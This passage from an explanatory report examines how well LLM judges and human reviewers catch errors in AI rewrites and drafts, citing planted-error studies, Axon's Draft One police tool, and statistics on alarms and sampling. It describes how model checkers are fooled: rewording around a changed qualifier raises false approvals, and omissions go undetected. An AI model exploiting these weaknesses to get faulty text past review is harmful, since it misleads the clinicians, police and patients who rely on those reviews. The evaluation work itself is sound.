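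**Claims that depend on context.** Claims that are each true on their own can combine into a false report. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a biography that mixes facts about a football coach and a swimmer, both called Dick Hanley. Each fact passes when checked separately, so the biography can score 100 percent. A plant report that covers two pumps has the same risk if its claims use "the pump" instead of "P-2".

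Connections between facts can be lost in the same way. One hospital summary in the study by Chung and colleagues gave septic shock as the reason a patient had a breathing tube, but the record showed that the tube was for procedures. A checker who tested the shock and the tube as separate claims could have passed both. The checker should therefore treat a stated cause, sequence or condition as a separate claim.

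**Permitted inferences.** Some claims are neither clearly supported nor clearly added. *FaithBench* gives its annotators two extra labels for these, "questionable" and "benign". A checker can settle many of them by asking whether the source's author could deny the claim, but this doesn't settle cases like "ran normally". Scoring such cases first as supported and then as added, as in the second row of the pump note's scores, shows how much they affect the result.

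**Errors in the source.** If the note gave the impossible restart time of 13:25, a rewrite that kept or flagged it would score as faithful. A rewrite that silently changed it to 14:25 would contradict the source, even if 14:25 were the correct time.

Automatic judges need an explicit instruction to check claims only against the source. The judge in *HalluScan* compares claims with both the supplied text and general knowledge. Such a judge could mark the faithful 13:25 as an error and approve the unsupported lesson about seal maintenance because it is true. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their models to judge only from the evidence supplied, which is the right rule for a rewrite. Checking whether the source itself is correct is a separate task for the author or someone who can inspect the pump.

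## How reliable automatic and human checks are

A claim-by-claim check is only as accurate as the model or person applying the labels. A checker may find no errors because the rewrites are faithful or because it missed the errors, and you can't tell which from the result alone. In the patient account study by Singh and colleagues, three physicians rated 300 retellings and flagged no omitted or altered facts. The study included no retellings with planted errors, so it doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

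Measuring a checker's reliability requires testing it on known errors, which can be done by adding one error to some of a set of faithful rewrites. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty rewrites the checker flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of faithful ones it flags. Both are necessary, because a checker that flags everything detects every error. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested model judges on step-by-step reasoning instead of rewrites. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, partly because it flagged texts too readily, including 29.6 percent of the unaltered ones.

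### One changed word in a reworded passage

In November 2026, Kaliutau ran a test of this kind on changed qualifiers, using 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words written by language models. Each passage contained one planted change, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams". Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 how often or how widely it applied, and 11 how exact it was.

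Each altered passage came in two versions. In one, only the qualifier differed from the source. In the other, Gemma 4 31B had also reworded every sentence except the altered one. Four models were given the full source and judged whether each version preserved its meaning. They should have rejected both versions, and the table shows how often they approved them instead.

| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
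|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |

Among passages with a usable verdict on both versions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 points (GLM) to 60 points (DeepSeek). No judge approved a passage with only the qualifier changed but rejected its reworded version.

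A likely reason is that a single changed word is easy to spot when the rest of the text is identical. When every sentence differs, the judge has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. A hospital that tested its judge by changing single words in otherwise identical notes would therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on real rewrites, which change most of the wording.

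In some false approvals, the checker detected the change but approved it anyway. One source said that people "often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only one, but approved it when the passage was also reworded, mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Of the 166 false approvals of reworded passages, 26 came with a reason that contained both the old and the new qualifier.

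The checklist, a short addition to the judge's instructions, listed what to check, including qualifications, negation, frequency and causal claims. It also ruled out any change in certainty "even if the overall topic and gist match". False approvals fell by between 24 points (GLM) and 76 points (DeepSeek). Part of this improvement probably comes from a clearer standard rather than closer reading. "Preserves the meaning" can be read loosely or strictly, as with the pump note, and the checklist specified the strict reading.

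The experiment's main gap is that it included no faithful full paraphrases, so it doesn't measure how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. The only good versions were copies of the source with a heading added. These were easy to judge, and the judges accepted 909 of 924. GLM accepted slightly fewer of these copies with the checklist (69 of 77) than without it (74 of 78), but the difference could be chance.

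Kaliutau also used only one rewriting model, and its rewrites often changed more than the planted qualifier. These side edits gave the judges extra reasons to reject, so the high approval rates are more worrying. They also make the checklist's effect harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a passage for a side edit. With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the "always" passage for both the planted change and a second change in the last sentence. The four judges are small or cheap models, so stronger ones might do better.

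### Planted omissions

A checklist of this kind works on words that a judge can see. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a test on clinical notes drafted from consultations. The researchers removed, added or altered one fact in a complete note, then checked whether a model judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. If the judge had to pick one, it would be right half the time by chance.

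Across eight judge setups, the flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Better prompt wording and voting among several answers didn't make the judges useful for finding omissions in single notes.

Listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note helped. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6 percent of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent, respectively. Both versions missed most omissions and failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

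The study's lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. The notes were drafts rather than rewrites. A rewrite should be easier to check because its source is a finished text, often a short one, and a checker can list the claims in that text more reliably than the facts in a long conversation.

Physicians may not share this weakness. The same paper cites a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and medicine, warns that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot.

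### Different counts from different judges

Published error rates also depend on which model did the counting. Singh and colleagues had three Gemini models check the same retellings of 1,000 exam cases for additions, counting only those that could change a diagnosis or treatment. In the retellings written in a clinician's voice, Gemini 3.8 Flash found at least one such addition in 23 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 61 percent. Flash-Lite had written the retellings, so a model doesn't always find fewer additions in its own work than other models do.

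All three judges' scores showed more additions in patients' accounts than in the clinical versions. But for accounts about money and work, the rate was almost four times the clinical rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and only one and a half times with Flash-Lite. Comparing two rewriting models' addition rates therefore makes sense only if one judge, with one set of instructions, scored both, and comparing rates from different studies is even riskier.

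*Averaging Bias* checked its models against one human annotator, who labelled 492 sentences from summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from the annotator's on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B's on as many as 29 percent. Some of these differences may be the annotator's errors, since only one person labelled the sentences.

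Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. For n judges with an average correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

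With r = 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

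*C2-Faith* reports more favorable results for combining judges. Its three models rarely failed on the same altered texts, and it estimates that together they could detect more than 98 percent of the altered texts. But this method flags a text if any one of the three judges flags it, so false alarms add up too.

### Agreement between human reviewers

Researchers usually check model judges against human reviewers, but human reviewers also disagree with one another. The three psychiatrists in the study by Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.64, even though they had helped develop the error categories and had each source next to its rewrite.

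More specific questions seem to improve agreement. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, raters checked reports on simulated interviews against 209 fixed items, and their average kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80. The list may not be the reason agreement was higher, because deciding whether a report mentions a symptom is easier than deciding whether a rewrite changed the source's meaning. In the clinical note benchmark, models also agreed more when they had written rules. Two models grading the importance of facts had a kappa of 0.18 without rules, while a different pair with rules reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts.

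Reviewers can find it as hard to agree on how serious an error is as on whether it exists. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test in which 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at planted errors in AI answers to health questions. Two reviewers judged whether each of 117 errors would change the diagnosis or the patient's care, and they agreed 69 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. Without those four types, agreement was 84 percent.

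People disagree about how much certainty a sentence expresses, as the low agreement in the validation of the certainty judge showed, and about whether the difference matters. This makes rewrites harder to check, because raised certainty is one of the most common changes. A plant or hospital can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which changes always count as errors, such as stating a suspected cause as fact.

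Estimates of how many errors people catch vary widely. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. The vendor has an interest in that result, and some of the extra errors may be false alarms. Still, the speech-recognition and AI-note results could both be right, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look wrong and an invented detail in a fluent note usually doesn't.

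### Police supervisors and AI-assisted reports

Reviewers who see only a finished report have to rely on how it reads. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested this with 92 US police supervisors who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports without knowing which involved AI. According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, officers had written 20 of the 80 with Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting reports from body-camera audio.

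The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. Their combined quality ratings did not differ significantly between the AI-assisted reports and the other reports, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). In a summary quoted by the ACLU, Adams wrote that this difference would move a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile on perceived accuracy.

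The accuracy result is only suggestive. Accuracy was one of several ratings, and the result only just reached significance and rests on a small number of AI-assisted reports. Those reports scored lower on all six ratings, but the ratings aren't independent evidence, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything.

Supervisors approved about 22 percent of the reports in both groups, so they were strict in general but no stricter with the Draft One reports, which they rated as less accurate and less complete. Adams and colleagues point out that Draft One works only from a transcript and must miss whatever nobody said aloud. The similar approval rates cast doubt on the ACLU's conclusion that experienced managers are not fooled by AI writing.

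These were drafted reports, but the problem applies equally to rewrites. Supervisors can't use style to choose which reports need a closer look, and when a report seems inaccurate overall, they need the source to tell which sentence to correct. Approval by experienced readers is weak evidence that a report is faithful if they haven't seen the source.

### Keeping the source and the first draft

A report can't be checked against an earlier draft that wasn't saved. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, found that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, didn't save its first draft or any later version. An officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. The audit log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed a statement about it, but not which words came from the model. An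 Axon product manager said the company had designed Draft One this way to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

EFF objected that nobody could tell whether the officer or the AI had introduced a false statement in a report. At the roundtable where the product manager spoke, an Axon director had defended the design by saying that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. That comparison leaves out the main difference, which is that word-processor drafts all come from the officer who will have to testify about them.

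This has partly changed since then. California's Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as Police1 reports, requires a disclosure on every page of an AI-assisted police report. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, according to the legal archive ETO AGORA. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps original drafts. The setting is off by default, is limited to the United States, and saves only the text as it stood before the officer edited it.

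Even with this setting on, the system doesn't store the extra details an officer types or dictates, according to the guide. The guide invites officers to enter these details without worrying about typos or grammar, and Draft One polishes them and works them into the narrative. That step is a rewrite, and the officer's rough text is its source. If an officer typed "think he had a knife" and Draft One changed it to "he had a knife", the saved draft would show only the second version. The recording might not settle the matter, because the officer may never have said it on camera.

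An organisation that may need to investigate errors later should keep the source, the model's rewrite and the approved version. Comparing the source with the rewrite shows what the model changed, and comparing the rewrite with the approved version shows what the reviewer corrected.

Axon also offers two settings to make officers read their drafts, but both are poor tests of accuracy. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a spy network made up of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. An officer can find these planted errors without checking the recording. The other setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything. Officers also have to alter drafts that are already accurate.

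### The arithmetic of alarms

How far to trust a checker's alarm depends on the share of rewrites that are faulty, as well as on the checker's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 rewrites, 100 of them faulty, with a checker that detects 80 percent of faulty rewrites and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. The checker flags 80 of the 100 faulty rewrites and 90 of the 900 good ones, so only 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47 percent, are correct.

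In general, if p is the share of faulty rewrites, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to the same judge with different shares of faulty rewrites.

| Faulty rewrites | Alarms per 1,000 rewrites | Alarms that are right | Faulty rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 20 |
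| 30% | 310 | 77% | 60 |

As rewriting models improve, a larger share of a judge's alarms will therefore be false, even if the judge stays the same. Reviewers who find that six alarms in seven are wrong may stop reading them carefully. Lowering the false alarm rate helps a great deal. If it fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, 82 percent of the alarms would be right when 10 percent of rewrites are faulty.

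A check can still be worthwhile when only 47 percent of the rewrites it flags are faulty. Reviewers would read 170 rewrites instead of 1,000 and find four-fifths of the faulty ones. Of the 830 unflagged rewrites, 2.4 percent would be faulty, compared with 10 percent of all 1,000.

Both methods miss most omissions. At the measured rates, if 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, checking facts separately would flag about 49 notes, half of them correctly, and miss 75 of the omissions. The single prompt would flag about 93 notes, 40 percent of them correctly, and miss 63. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also reports that none of its benchmark thresholds carried over to notes from commercial products, so each organisation would have to measure these rates on its own reports.

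### How many reports to sample

Because a judge misses some errors, people should also read a random sample of the rewrites that it didn't flag. A sample without errors doesn't mean there are none. If a share p of all rewrites is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty rewrite in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

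p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 60 checked reports contains an error, the upper limit on the true share of faulty reports is 4.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of reports checked approximates this limit, here giving 5 percent. If one of the 60 is faulty, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent at the same confidence would take 299 reports with no errors.

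When estimating an error rate, the number of reports sampled matters much more than their share of the total. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, less than 5 percent. A random sample of 356 notes without errors would still have put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.8 percent. This calculation doesn't work for reports that users choose to send in, since they may pick the ones that went unusually well or badly.

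Small samples also leave uncertainty about how many of the errors a judge flags are real. In *One note in three*, an independent clinician confirmed all 12 errors in one sample of the system's findings, but the 95 percent interval for the share of correct findings extended down to 75.8 percent.

These limits hold only if the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors finds none in 60 reports, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of errors, roughly the ratio in the vendor's comparison of clinicians with its automated reviewer, the true rate could be almost 20 percent.

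Planting known errors in the sampled reports is the way to find out which of these applies. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a dropped "probably" or a missing time, and someone has to remove them before the reports go back into use. This test also needs a fairly large number of errors. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50, the measured detection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent.
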